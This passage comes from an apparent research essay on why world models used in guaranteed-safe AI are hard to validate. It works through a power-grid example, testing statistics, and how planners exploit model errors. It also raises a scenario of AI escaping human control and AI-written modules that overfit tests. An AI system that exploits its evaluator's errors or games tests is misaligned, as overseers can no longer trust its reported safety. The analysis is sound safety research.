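Finally, testers must detect failures when they happen. If the island's meter records the frequency once a minute, it misses five out of six dips that last ten seconds. When only one failure in six shows up in the log, a log with no failures supports a bound of 18/n instead of 3/n. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial reports no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial checked for them.

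Some failures don't appear in the record because somebody prevents them. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after a vehicle brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, often with a simulation. Similarly, if an operator on the island cuts off a factory to save the grid, the record doesn't show whether the grid would have failed, and the utility can't use the model it is testing to find out.

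### Module failures and interaction failures

Testing modules is much faster than testing the whole model. A turbine manufacturer can run thousands of trials on a test bench and pool the records of every turbine of the same type, but the utility has only one island. If good module tests could replace most of the whole-model trials, testing would take much less time.

When the composed model fails a trial, either at least one module was wrong about the inputs it received, or none was and the failure came from an interaction error. The probability that one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so for m modules

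P(failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ + p_int

Here pᵢ is the failure rate of module i and p_int is the rate of interaction failures. The inequality holds even if the failures are correlated, but each pᵢ must be the module's failure rate on the inputs it receives inside the joined model.

Suppose a model joins twenty modules, each with a failure rate of at most one in a million, and the joined model has passed 3,000 trials. The table shows what better evidence about the modules or the joined model would achieve.

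| Evidence | All modules together | Interactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules at 10⁻⁶, 3,000 whole-model trials | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.00102 |
| Modules at 10⁻⁹, 3,000 whole-model trials | 0.00000002 | 0.001 | 0.00100002 |
| Modules at 10⁻⁶, 150,000 whole-model trials | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |

Making every module a thousand times more reliable reduces the total by 2 percent, because only more whole-model trials can lower the interaction term. At one trial a day, 150,000 trials take about 410 years.

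The module tests don't improve on the whole-model trials in the first row. A module failure that spoils the final output would have shown up in those trials too, so 3,000 clean trials already bound the total failure rate at 0.001. Module tests can strengthen the guarantee only if developers have another reason to believe that interaction failures occur at a rate below 0.001.

The table is also slightly too favourable if all 21 bounds come from tests, because each bound has a 5 percent chance of resulting from a lucky run. To be 95 percent confident that all of them hold, the utility needs to use about 6/n instead of 3/n. This doubles the interaction term to 0.002.

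### From single steps to whole runs

Dalrymple and colleagues use the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ to discount a proof of safety over a run of n steps. The model is right about the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, and right about each later step with probability at least 1 − ε if it was right about all the earlier ones. It is therefore right throughout, so that the proof applies to the real system, with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is about 37 percent. The true probability of staying safe may be higher, since not every modelling error leads to harm.

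The multiplication requires ε to limit the chance of error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. An average error rate isn't enough, because it doesn't determine how many runs contain errors. If the model is wrong at one step in a thousand on average and each run has a thousand steps, every run might contain exactly one error, or all the errors might fall in one run out of a thousand, leaving 99.9 percent of runs free of error.

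The utility could measure ε by comparing one-step predictions with the log and counting the misses. For 99 percent assurance over 1,000 steps, it needs an ε of about 0.00001. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300,000 steps without a miss, or 300 clean runs of 1,000 steps. Testing whole runs directly takes the same amount of data, since 3/300 is 1 percent. In general, assurance of 1 − δ takes about 3/δ clean runs, whether the utility counts missed steps or failed runs. For 99 percent assurance over a year of operation, it needs about 300 clean years of data.

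Counting steps therefore saves no testing, and it requires assuming that successive steps are independent, even though one minute on a power grid is usually much like the next. The utility must also set a strict enough tolerance for each step that small errors can't add up to a dangerous one over a free run.

### The case against testing for ultra-high reliability

Engineers encountered these numbers when computers began to control aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this target is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

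Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

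Debugging doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. The system then fails only if at least two versions are wrong about the same input. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion inputs. If the failures are not independent, the system's failure rate depends on how often two versions fail together, which has to be as rare as the target for the whole system.

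Testing can't establish a very low rate of joint failure. If versions of a program fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing has about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failures. If each version fails on its own once in 100,000 hours, an analyst who takes the century without joint failures as proof that the versions fail independently will underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

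Joint failures and interaction errors are different, but both add directly to the system's failure rate, so both must be as rare as the guarantee requires. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show that a model of such interactions is inaccurate, but never that it is accurate for ultra-reliable software.

They allow for one exception in theory. If a system receives only one input a month and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough. The island's model may well run that fast, but every trial of the whole model also needs an observation of the real island, and those come more slowly.

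Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an assessor begins with no opinion about the failure rate and observes t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Eight years without a failure therefore give even odds of another eight without one. An assessor who wants to conclude that a system has even odds of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, must essentially believe this before the test begins.

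They doubted that other evidence could justify such a belief. If a team's previous k systems all met the target and the assessor had no prior opinion of the team, the next system has a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2) of meeting it, or about 92 percent after ten successes. Engineers can also calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts, but they usually rely on the design for how the parts interact, so the calculation repeats any omission in the design. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they thought not nearly enough. British nuclear guidelines of the time set a much lower limit on the reliability that could be claimed, and did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

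### How far prior evidence can help

Later researchers accept that the prior belief matters and try to state it as cautiously as possible. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one least favourable to the reliability claim.

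For a clean record, the least favourable distribution puts the 90 percent exactly at g and the other 10 percent just above b, the bound that the assessor wants to establish. If her prior confidence is θ, the number of clean trials needed for 95 percent confidence in b is about

N = ln(19·(1 − θ)/θ) / (b − g)

The 19 appears because 95 percent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to autonomous vehicles. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show that the vehicles cause no more such accidents per mile than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the vehicles are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million.

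The table applies the same formula to the island. The utility wants to show that its model fails at most one trial in a thousand, and θ is the utility's prior confidence that the true failure rate is at most one in 100,000.

| Prior confidence θ | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,190 |
| 50% | 2,970 |
| 90% | 750 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence can therefore reduce the number of tests needed to a quarter of what the rule of three requires. With fewer tests than that, the conclusion comes mostly from the prior belief. No number of passed tests can support a bound below g, because the stated belief allows the rate to be exactly g.

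The method's value depends on how θ is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving a vehicle a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings it to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. This works when the doubt is about a small piece of software. For interaction errors, the utility would need grounds for 90 percent confidence that its model omits no important coupling, and verifying the software doesn't provide those grounds.

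Replacing a module makes the composed model a new version, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts only tests of the same version as evidence. Zhao and colleagues also give some weight to tests of the old version, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new one is no worse. If the old version of a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a failure and the assessor is 99 percent confident, the new version needs about 19 million more. At 80 percent confidence, it needs about 170 million. Developers who value modules because they are easy to swap would likewise have to run many more trials of the whole model after each swap.

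A single failure can also undo much of the confidence gained from passed tests, and how much depends on what the log records. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor's stated beliefs allow for an accurate monitor that never raises false alarms. In the worst case, one false alarm then rules out an accurate monitor, and no number of later successes restores confidence. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the same method lets confidence recover after a finite number of successes. The less detailed log thus supports a more optimistic conclusion about the same monitor. A utility should therefore record whether each miss came from a module or from an interaction, as far as it can tell.

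### Sampling rare events inside the model

Rare-event sampling estimates very small probabilities with few simulated runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surges in the island's demand module follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2.5 megawatts, and that the modelled frequency drops below 49 hertz whenever a surge exceeds 35 megawatts. The modelled probability of such a drop is e⁻¹⁴, or about 8 in ten million. If the utility drew surges at random, it would see one drop in about 1.2 million runs on average.

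Importance sampling gets there faster by drawing the surges from another distribution q, in which large ones are common, and then correcting for the change:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the surge in run i, and fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the modelled frequency drops below 49 hertz and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) compares how likely the surge is in the demand module with how likely it is under q. If q is exponential with a mean of 35 megawatts, 37 percent of the runs end in a drop below 49 hertz, and 1,000 runs estimate the probability with a standard error of about 14 percent of its value. Drawing surges from p instead would require about 64 million runs for the same precision.

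This is a good way to find out what a model implies, but it can't validate the model, because both fail and p come from the model. More runs bring the estimate closer to the model's probability, which may be far from the real probability on the island. If television finals and similar events cause one real surge in 10,000 to exceed 35 megawatts, the estimate is about 120 times too low, yet its standard error is still 14 percent. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need fully specified prior beliefs, detailed failure data or an already validated simulation.

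Testers can use importance sampling on the real system when they can create the conditions safely, for instance on a test track. They observe whether the system fails instead of computing whether it would. But they still need p, the frequency of each condition in ordinary use, and records contain the least information about the rarest conditions.

Importance sampling cannot detect a failure that depends on a coupling missing from the model. The island's model omits the town's cooling-water pump, so in the model a local power cut never stops the turbine. If the utility uses importance sampling to estimate how often a power cut stops the turbine, both the estimate and its standard error will be exactly zero, however many runs it makes.

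## Why is validation weakest where a safety guarantee is needed most?

Prediction checks, identification experiments and stress tests all work best in conditions that are common, familiar or safe to create. People mostly want safety guarantees for other conditions. The argument that this mismatch is hard to avoid has five premises:

1. Guarantees matter most for outcomes that are severe and rare, or that have never happened.
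2. Observations of such outcomes are few, and producing more may be unsafe.
3. Modules interact differently in those conditions, because equipment reaches its limits, switches trip, and couplings that were negligible before become strong.
4. A capable planner selects actions by the model's own predictions, so it tends to select actions about which the model is too optimistic.
5. Deploying a powerful AI system changes the world that the model describes.

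If all five premises are true of a system, its composed model can pass every available test and still be wrong in the cases the guarantee was meant to cover. But each premise has exceptions, and some systems are exceptions to most of the five.

### Severe and rare outcomes

Suppose an ordinary power cut costs the island £20,000 and happens once a month, while a collapse that destroys the turbine would cost £500 million and has a 1 percent chance of happening in any decade. Over a decade, ordinary cuts cost £2.4 million and the collapse costs £5 million on average. The utility can also learn from one ordinary cut how to prevent the next, but it can't do this after a collapse because the turbine is gone.

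The first premise is about where a proof adds most, which may not be where most of the harm occurs, because frequent failures do a lot of harm too. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. A guarantee for those early bridges would have been valuable, and anyone could have checked it against the collapses. But where failures are that common, ordinary statistics soon show which designs are unsafe, so a proof adds less.

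The second premise has wide support among people who build world models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that rare faults and safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, list near-failure driving data and rare economic events as examples of data that developers cannot easily collect. They also mention a robotaxi that did not model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging the person. Ordinary driving records contain almost no examples of that situation, and nobody would stage one to collect data.

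People are good at spotting physically absurd predictions, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose getting around the shortage by showing people pairs of sequences generated by the world model and asking which is more realistic. They then train the model to generate the preferred sequence more often. Most of the comparisons cover situations where several versions of the model disagree. In simulated mazes of ten by ten cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6 to 97.2 percent without new data from the maze.

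In those experiments, however, a program that knew the true rules made the comparisons. The method also targets coarse errors, such as an agent walking through a wall. A power engineer would reject a simulation with negative demand, but she couldn't tell by looking whether the frequency would fall to 49.1 or 48.9 hertz after a double fault.

### Limits, thresholds and hidden couplings

A model can fit every record and still fail just outside the recorded range. Suppose the island's plant automatically covers 80 percent of any loss of power until it has used up a reserve of 20 megawatts. Each megawatt still missing lowers the frequency by 0.03 hertz. Rooftop solar panels supply 15 megawatts, and they all disconnect if the frequency falls below 49.5 hertz. The table gives the lowest frequency predicted by each of three models, the last of which matches the real island.

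| Power lost | Model without limits | Model with the reserve limit | Model with the reserve limit and the panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 49.94 Hz | 49.94 Hz | 49.94 Hz |
| 25 MW | 49.85 Hz | 49.85 Hz | 49.85 Hz |
| 30 MW | 49.82 Hz | 49.70 Hz | 49.70 Hz |
| 40 MW | 49.76 Hz | 49.40 Hz | 48.95 Hz |

If the utility has never recorded a loss of more than 25 megawatts, all three models match its records perfectly, but only the last one predicts that a 40-megawatt loss takes the frequency below 49 hertz. Something similar happened in the 1996 blackout, when the direct-current line's converters reached their limits.

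Engineers often know such limits without having seen the whole system reach them. The manufacturer knows the plant's reserve, and the panels' data sheet gives the frequency at which they disconnect. Engineers can test both on a bench. A composed model that contains both facts combines them correctly, even if nobody has seen them act together, and this is one of the best reasons to build models from modules. Extreme conditions can also simplify a system, since a plant that has disconnected itself no longer affects the frequency. The third premise is strongest for limits and couplings that no module contains, such as the plant's dependence on the town's cooling-water pump.

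### How a planner selects errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans. The model predicts the value of each plan with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction. Because the true values are equal, this is the plan whose value the model overestimates most.

The largest of n errors is below x only if all of them are. If Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x standard deviations, then

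P(largest error < x) = Φ(x)ⁿ

With n = 1,000, this probability reaches one half at x = 3.20. The largest error averages slightly more, 3.24, because very large errors pull the average up. The model therefore overrates the chosen plan by about 3.2 standard deviations, although its average error over all plans is zero.

| Number of plans compared | Average overrating of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
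| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions. The three-option case in the table is the paper's illustration, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*.

On the island, let σ be 0.1 hertz, and suppose the frequency would really fall to 48.9 hertz under all 1,000 plans. The planner chooses a plan for which the model predicts about 49.22 hertz, above the limit of 49. A tester who checks randomly chosen plans finds no average error, and sees the model overrate a plan by more than 0.3 hertz only about once in 740 checks. But the model overrates the planner's chosen plan by that much about three times in four.

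Formal proofs do not remove the effect. Suppose an error in the world model lets one unsafe plan in a thousand pass verification. If an AI system proposes 1,000 unsafe plans, and each passes or fails independently, the probability that at least one passes is 63 percent. With 5,000 plans, it exceeds 99 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about safety specifications. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate for a strong planner to work under it. The same reasoning applies to the world model.

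The assumptions behind the figure of 3.2 are harsh, though. Real plans differ in quality. If their true values are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of τ, the average overrating among 1,000 plans is

3.24·σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

When τ is three times as large as σ, the overrating is only about 1.0σ, and the chosen plan is much better than average. Similar plans also share errors, so the planner has fewer independent chances to find a large one. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.75, the overrating for equally good plans falls by half, to 1.6σ.

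Developers who know σ and τ can correct for the selection by moving each prediction towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. But σ must describe the model's errors for every plan the planner considers, including plans unlike anything anyone has tried.

### Can an accurate model avoid exploitation?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies the problem without assuming a particular distribution of errors. It defines a world model as exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that every imperfect model is exploitable if the planner can choose from a set of policies that includes all small variations of at least one policy that sometimes tries every action. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and trivial cases in which all policies are equally good. Restricting the planner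 to near-optimal policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

The theorem covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions, and the wrong rankings it guarantees may involve tiny differences in value. The paper therefore also asks how far ahead one can plan without a large wrong ranking. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and call a wrong ranking large if model and reality each prefer their own choice by more than 1. Let δ be the largest error the model makes in the probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions. In this case, the paper's formula for the safe horizon simplifies to

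H = 1 + 1/√δ

H is measured in effective steps, roughly the number of future steps that affect the planner's decision. If δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon to 101 steps. To cover a day of one-minute steps on the island, δ would have to be about one in two million.

This result is encouraging for short plans with accurate models. However, δ is the error for the worst combination of state and action, including combinations that were never recorded, so a low average error in tests doesn't show that δ is small.

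### Measured cases

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured exploitation directly by checking a planner's plans as it searched for longer. They used published world models for simulated tasks, such as moving through a door in a wall to reach a goal. The planner, called the cross-entropy method, runs for 30 rounds. In each round it tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 for which the model predicts the best results, and generates similar sequences for the next round. After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the simulator to see whether it worked.

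| Task | Highest success rate during the search | Success rate of the final plan | Share of problems solved earlier that the final plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 7% |

On the Wall task, success peaked after 11 rounds of planning and had fallen to 28 percent after 60, while the outcomes the model predicted kept improving. A developer looking only at those predictions would have concluded that more planning was making the plans better.

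Exploitation was common but far from universal across the 13 tested combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent.

Limiting every action to the range in the training data reduced the loss on the Wall task from 52 to 37 percent but left it at 16 percent on Cube, where the planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly. The model's own output also did not reliably identify the bad plans. Given one working and one failing plan, the best score based on the model's predictions identified the failing one 56 percent of the time on Wall and 63 percent on Cube, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

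A different check worked much better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the movement between two successive states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match the movements inferred from the predicted states. Success on the Wall task rose from 39 to 76 percent. The planner had been exploiting a fault in the training data, where some recorded positions disagreed with the images. A model retrained on corrected positions reached 82 percent.

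Exploitation can also happen while an AI system learns inside a world model, before it acts in the real world. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes this as more serious than ordinary prediction error, because training rewards whatever behaviour the model wrongly predicts will succeed. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show a robot arm whose grasp succeeds in the model's generated video but fails in reality. As training changes the robot's behaviour, its actions also become less like those in the model's training data, so the model's errors grow. *HaWMPO* (2026) reports better results from taking such errors into account. Its method reached an average success rate of 63.7 percent on simulated tasks, 6.9 percentage points higher than an earlier method called WMPO.

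But training inside an imperfect model can still work well. Jiang and colleagues raised the average success rate on four groups of simulated tasks from 40.5 to 69.5 percent. Training directly in the target environment, with the same budget of 2,500 attempts, reached only 44.6 percent. They kept the imagined sequences short by starting many of them just before the critical moment, and saved 1,000 of the 2,500 attempts for correcting the model with data from the partly trained robot. The island's utility couldn't collect such data without running the AI controller before its safety proof was ready.

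Other results show that better planning does not necessarily lead to more exploitation of the model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual results on one task, probably because the planner looked only a few steps ahead and replanned after each step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predicted return was too high by about 2, rising to about 2.5 with a longer planning horizon. The researchers had expected some overestimation because of how they trained the model's estimate of long-term value. They found no evidence that combining sampling with a gradient-based search, which follows the slope of the predictions uphill, exploited the model more than sampling alone.

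Replanning after every step improves safety less when a single mistake is irreversible. The island's controller can correct a small drop in frequency a second later, but it can't quickly reconnect the solar panels once they have disconnected.

A model can also pass a strong validation test before anyone optimises a policy against it. *WoVR+* (2026) compared robots' success rates in a learned model with their success rates in reality for six task-policy pairs, using 120 attempts in each setting per pair, and found a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence about policies that developers chose without using the model, but weaker evidence about a policy trained to succeed in it, because training may have favoured behaviour that exploits the model's errors.

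### How deployment changes the world

Even a model that was accurate before an AI system started work may become inaccurate because of what the system does. Suppose the island's AI controller also sets the price of electricity, and lowers it whenever the plant has power to spare. Islanders then install software that starts charging their cars as soon as the price drops. If 5,000 cars each draw 7 kilowatts, demand jumps by 35 megawatts within seconds. The demand module permits a rise of at most 20 megawatts in ten seconds, a limit based on years when nobody had a reason to charge their car the moment the price dropped.

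Dalrymple and colleagues accept this premise and use it to argue against empirical testing. They write that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change. In one of their examples, human drivers who get used to autonomous vehicles may drive more aggressively around them, which would invalidate a failure rate measured earlier. Economists call the same idea the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a policy based on a model of past behaviour can fail when people adapt to the policy.

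The premise doesn't apply equally to every module. A turbine responds to an instruction in the same way whether a person or an AI system sends it, although new instructions may expose behaviour that nobody has recorded. Small deployments may also change very little. For slow changes, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a limited period and verifying it again before renewing the approval. If 50 islanders a week installed the charging software, the jump in demand would grow by 0.35 megawatts a week, and the utility would have about a year to notice. But if a car manufacturer sent the software to all 5,000 cars overnight, the utility's next review would come too late.

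Monitoring the model during operation, which they also recommend, could reveal the jump as it happened, but this would help only if a backup system could then bring the grid to a safe state within seconds.

### When AI systems write the modules

Programmes such as ARIA's expect AI systems to write much of the world model. If the same AI system writes several modules, they may contain the same mistake. In the earlier confusion over "delivered power", neither module subtracted the 6 megawatts used by the plant's pumps and fans. Two human teams might discover this when they compare their work. If one AI system writes both modules and forgets the pumps and fans in each, the modules will agree, and the composed model will overstate the supply by 6 megawatts.

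Engineers call it a "common-mode failure" when parts fail together for the same reason. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world-model safety, lists this as a risk for systems that use the same data and internal representations both to predict the future and to choose or evaluate actions. The survey also notes that a world model's value as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates.

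Shared errors make additional reviewers less useful. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 10 percent of the errors in a module. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, all three miss only 0.1 percent. But if they are copies of one model, and half of what each misses comes from a misunderstanding they share, they will all miss at least 5 percent of the errors, however many copies the utility adds. There is little direct evidence on AI-written modules, but Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that human programmers also share errors to some degree.

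AI-written modules may also fit known tests too closely. An AI system can write 1,000 versions of a grid module in the time an engineer takes to write one. If developers keep the version that best matches the available records, the selection effect described above for plans makes its score look better than its future performance. A language model may also have read published studies of the test case. It could then write a model that reproduces the 1996 blackout by copying the repairs engineers made afterwards, but fails in the next blackout.

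Developers can reduce these risks by using AI systems from different companies, asking some of them to look for missing couplings, and keeping some records secret until the final test. AI reviewers may well notice omissions that a small team of engineers would miss. But secret records of severe events run out quickly. If the island has had three severe faults in twenty years, the utility has three such tests, and each loses much of its value once developers use the result to change the model.

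### Four replies from the authors of the framework

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They give three general replies and one about human behaviour. These replies are easier to judge if we separate whether a sufficiently accurate model can exist from whether its users can confirm that they have one.

Their first reply is that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself. Developers can keep every description of the island that fits the records and require the controller to be safe under all of them, or under all but a small, stated share. The guarantee then becomes weaker where knowledge is poor, as it should. This would solve the earlier problem of two models that fit the same controller's records, because a verifier that checked the new controller against both would reject it.

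Averaging over candidate descriptions works only if one of them is close enough to the truth. If none of them includes the town's cooling-water pump, averaging them won't add it. The utility could add a last candidate called "something we haven't thought of" and give it a probability of 1 percent. But this candidate makes no predictions, so a cautious verifier has to treat it as unsafe, and the guarantee can't exceed 99 percent. Lowering that 1 percent requires evidence about conditions nobody has tested. For the same reason, an error probability ε measured under the old controller may be far too low for the new one.

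The reply about human behaviour is stronger than it may first appear. The authors doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and easy to understand, so they rely on sets of possible actions, such as those allowed by the demand module's 20-megawatt limit. A planner can't exploit wrong predictions about which of these actions people will take, because the proof doesn't use such predictions. The proof also holds if people adapt to the AI system, as long as their new behaviour stays within the set.

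We still need to confirm that the set is wide enough, and an efficient planner makes any mistake about its width more harmful. Suppose human operators on the island have always kept 40 megawatts in reserve out of habit. The demand module allows for surges of up to 20 megawatts, so an AI controller that tries to save fuel keeps only 20 in reserve, which is all the proof requires. A surge of 25 megawatts would have been harmless under the human operators, but now it causes a power cut.

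Another reply to sceptics is that dangerous AI systems would themselves need accurate world models. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system escapes human control by carrying out complicated plans very reliably, which would require it to predict the consequences of its actions well. A sceptic who fears such systems therefore can't consistently deny that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.

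This is a good argument that such a model exists, at least in those scenarios, but it gives less support to the claim that people could obtain the model and check it in time. The AI system's knowledge may be spread through a neural network that nobody can read. If people ask the system to write its knowledge down, they are relying on a module written by the AI they want to check.

A dangerous plan and a safety guarantee also need different kinds of accuracy. An attacker who wants to cause a blackout needs to understand only one route to it, and can choose one that is easy to predict, while a guarantee against blackouts has to cover every route. The attacker can also adjust when something unexpected happens, so even a reliable attack doesn't require predicting everything accurately in advance. And some AI systems could do great harm through incompetence, without an accurate model of anything.

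The most general reply is that every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world that could be wrong. Someone who relies on testing, for example, assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests. The assumptions in a world model have the advantage of being explicit, so regulators and the public can examine and dispute them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

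This is largely right as a comparison between strategies, and it is a reason not to reject world models in favour of testing alone. But it doesn't make any particular guarantee more likely to be true. Developers can also write down only the assumptions they know they are making. The island's model, for example, assumes that the cooling water doesn't depend on the town's power supply, but that assumption isn't written anywhere in it.

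Some strategies also require fewer assumptions than others. An engineer can trust a fuse to keep a cable from overheating without predicting what consumers will do. She needs only a model of the fuse and the cable, and she can test both to destruction. The reply is therefore weakest when restricting what the AI system can do would make a large part of the world model unnecessary.

### Where the argument loses most of its force

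The argument is weak for systems whose dangerous conditions testers can create cheaply and safely, whose parts interact in a few known ways, and whose specification doesn't depend on how people respond. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

A DNA synthesiser may be required to refuse every sequence on a fixed list. Testers can submit all the listed sequences to its control software thousands of times without producing any DNA, so dangerous cases are as easy to observe as harmless ones. The software has few interacting parts, so its developers can prove that it refuses the listed sequences whatever else the user does. The proof doesn't rely on predictions about people or biology, so a planner can't exploit errors in them. Criminals may respond by ordering harmless-looking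 fragments and joining them elsewhere, but this doesn't invalidate the proof about the machine.

The narrow specification in that last example, "This machine never makes a listed sequence", is much easier to guarantee than "Nobody uses this machine to cause an epidemic", but it does not rule out such misuse. The second claim requires a model of biology, other laboratories and human behaviour, and all five premises apply again. Even the narrow claim depends on the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the equipment, so they want proofs to extend to sensors and processors.

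Parts of the island's system are similarly bounded. The utility could install a relay that takes the AI controller offline and returns the plant to its old controller whenever the frequency falls below 49.7 hertz. Engineers can feed the relay every frequency from 47 to 52 hertz on a test bench, in any order, and confirm that it switches in time. Whether the old controller can then save the grid depends on the whole island, but the utility has years of records of that controller operating.

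At the other extreme, the most ambitious example in the 2024 paper is an AI system that would design interventions to stabilise the Earth's climate. Its world model would have to predict how the climate responds to interventions that nobody has carried out, and those predictions could be tested only on the Earth itself.

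## What can support a prediction that cannot be tested directly?

Engineers can't test a climate intervention on a second Earth, and they wouldn't drain the coolant from a working nuclear reactor to check an accident model. They support such predictions mainly by testing parts and small copies of the system, reasoning from well-established physical laws, widening the model until it should contain whatever might happen, or keeping the system within conditions they have already tested. Each method adds an assumption, and only some can reveal an unknown coupling.

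### From separate parts to small copies of the whole

Reactor engineers test individual parts first and then the whole system. According to *A state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2017), a separate-effects test examines one component or process, often at full size and under conditions the experimenters know well. An integral-effects test simulates an accident in a smaller copy of the whole cooling system, usually with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

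Separate-effects tests provide data for the modules of a "system code", a program that simulates the plant. Integral-effects tests check what the program predicts when its modules run together. They test the whole model, but against observations from a rig instead of a reactor.

A scaling argument has to connect the test rig to the plant. Engineers write the laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy in terms of ratios without units, then build the rig so that the most important ratios are the same as in the plant. They can't match all of them at once. For example, if a leaking water tank is copied with every length cut to a quarter, the copy holds 1/64 of the water and its hole has 1/16 of the area. The water leaves at half the speed, because speed is proportional to the square root of the depth. The flow is therefore 1/32 of the original, and the copy empties in half the time. Halving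 the area of the hole makes the emptying times match, but the hole is then out of proportion to the tank, and the water still leaves at half the speed.

A well-known distortion of this kind affected tests of what happens after a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its coolant. Emergency water reaches the core from below by falling through the downcomer, a gap inside the wall of the reactor vessel. The hot wall boils some of the water, and the rising steam delays the rest. The hot wall delayed the water by 10 seconds in an American rig called Semiscale, but by only 0.5 to 1 second in another rig, LOFT.

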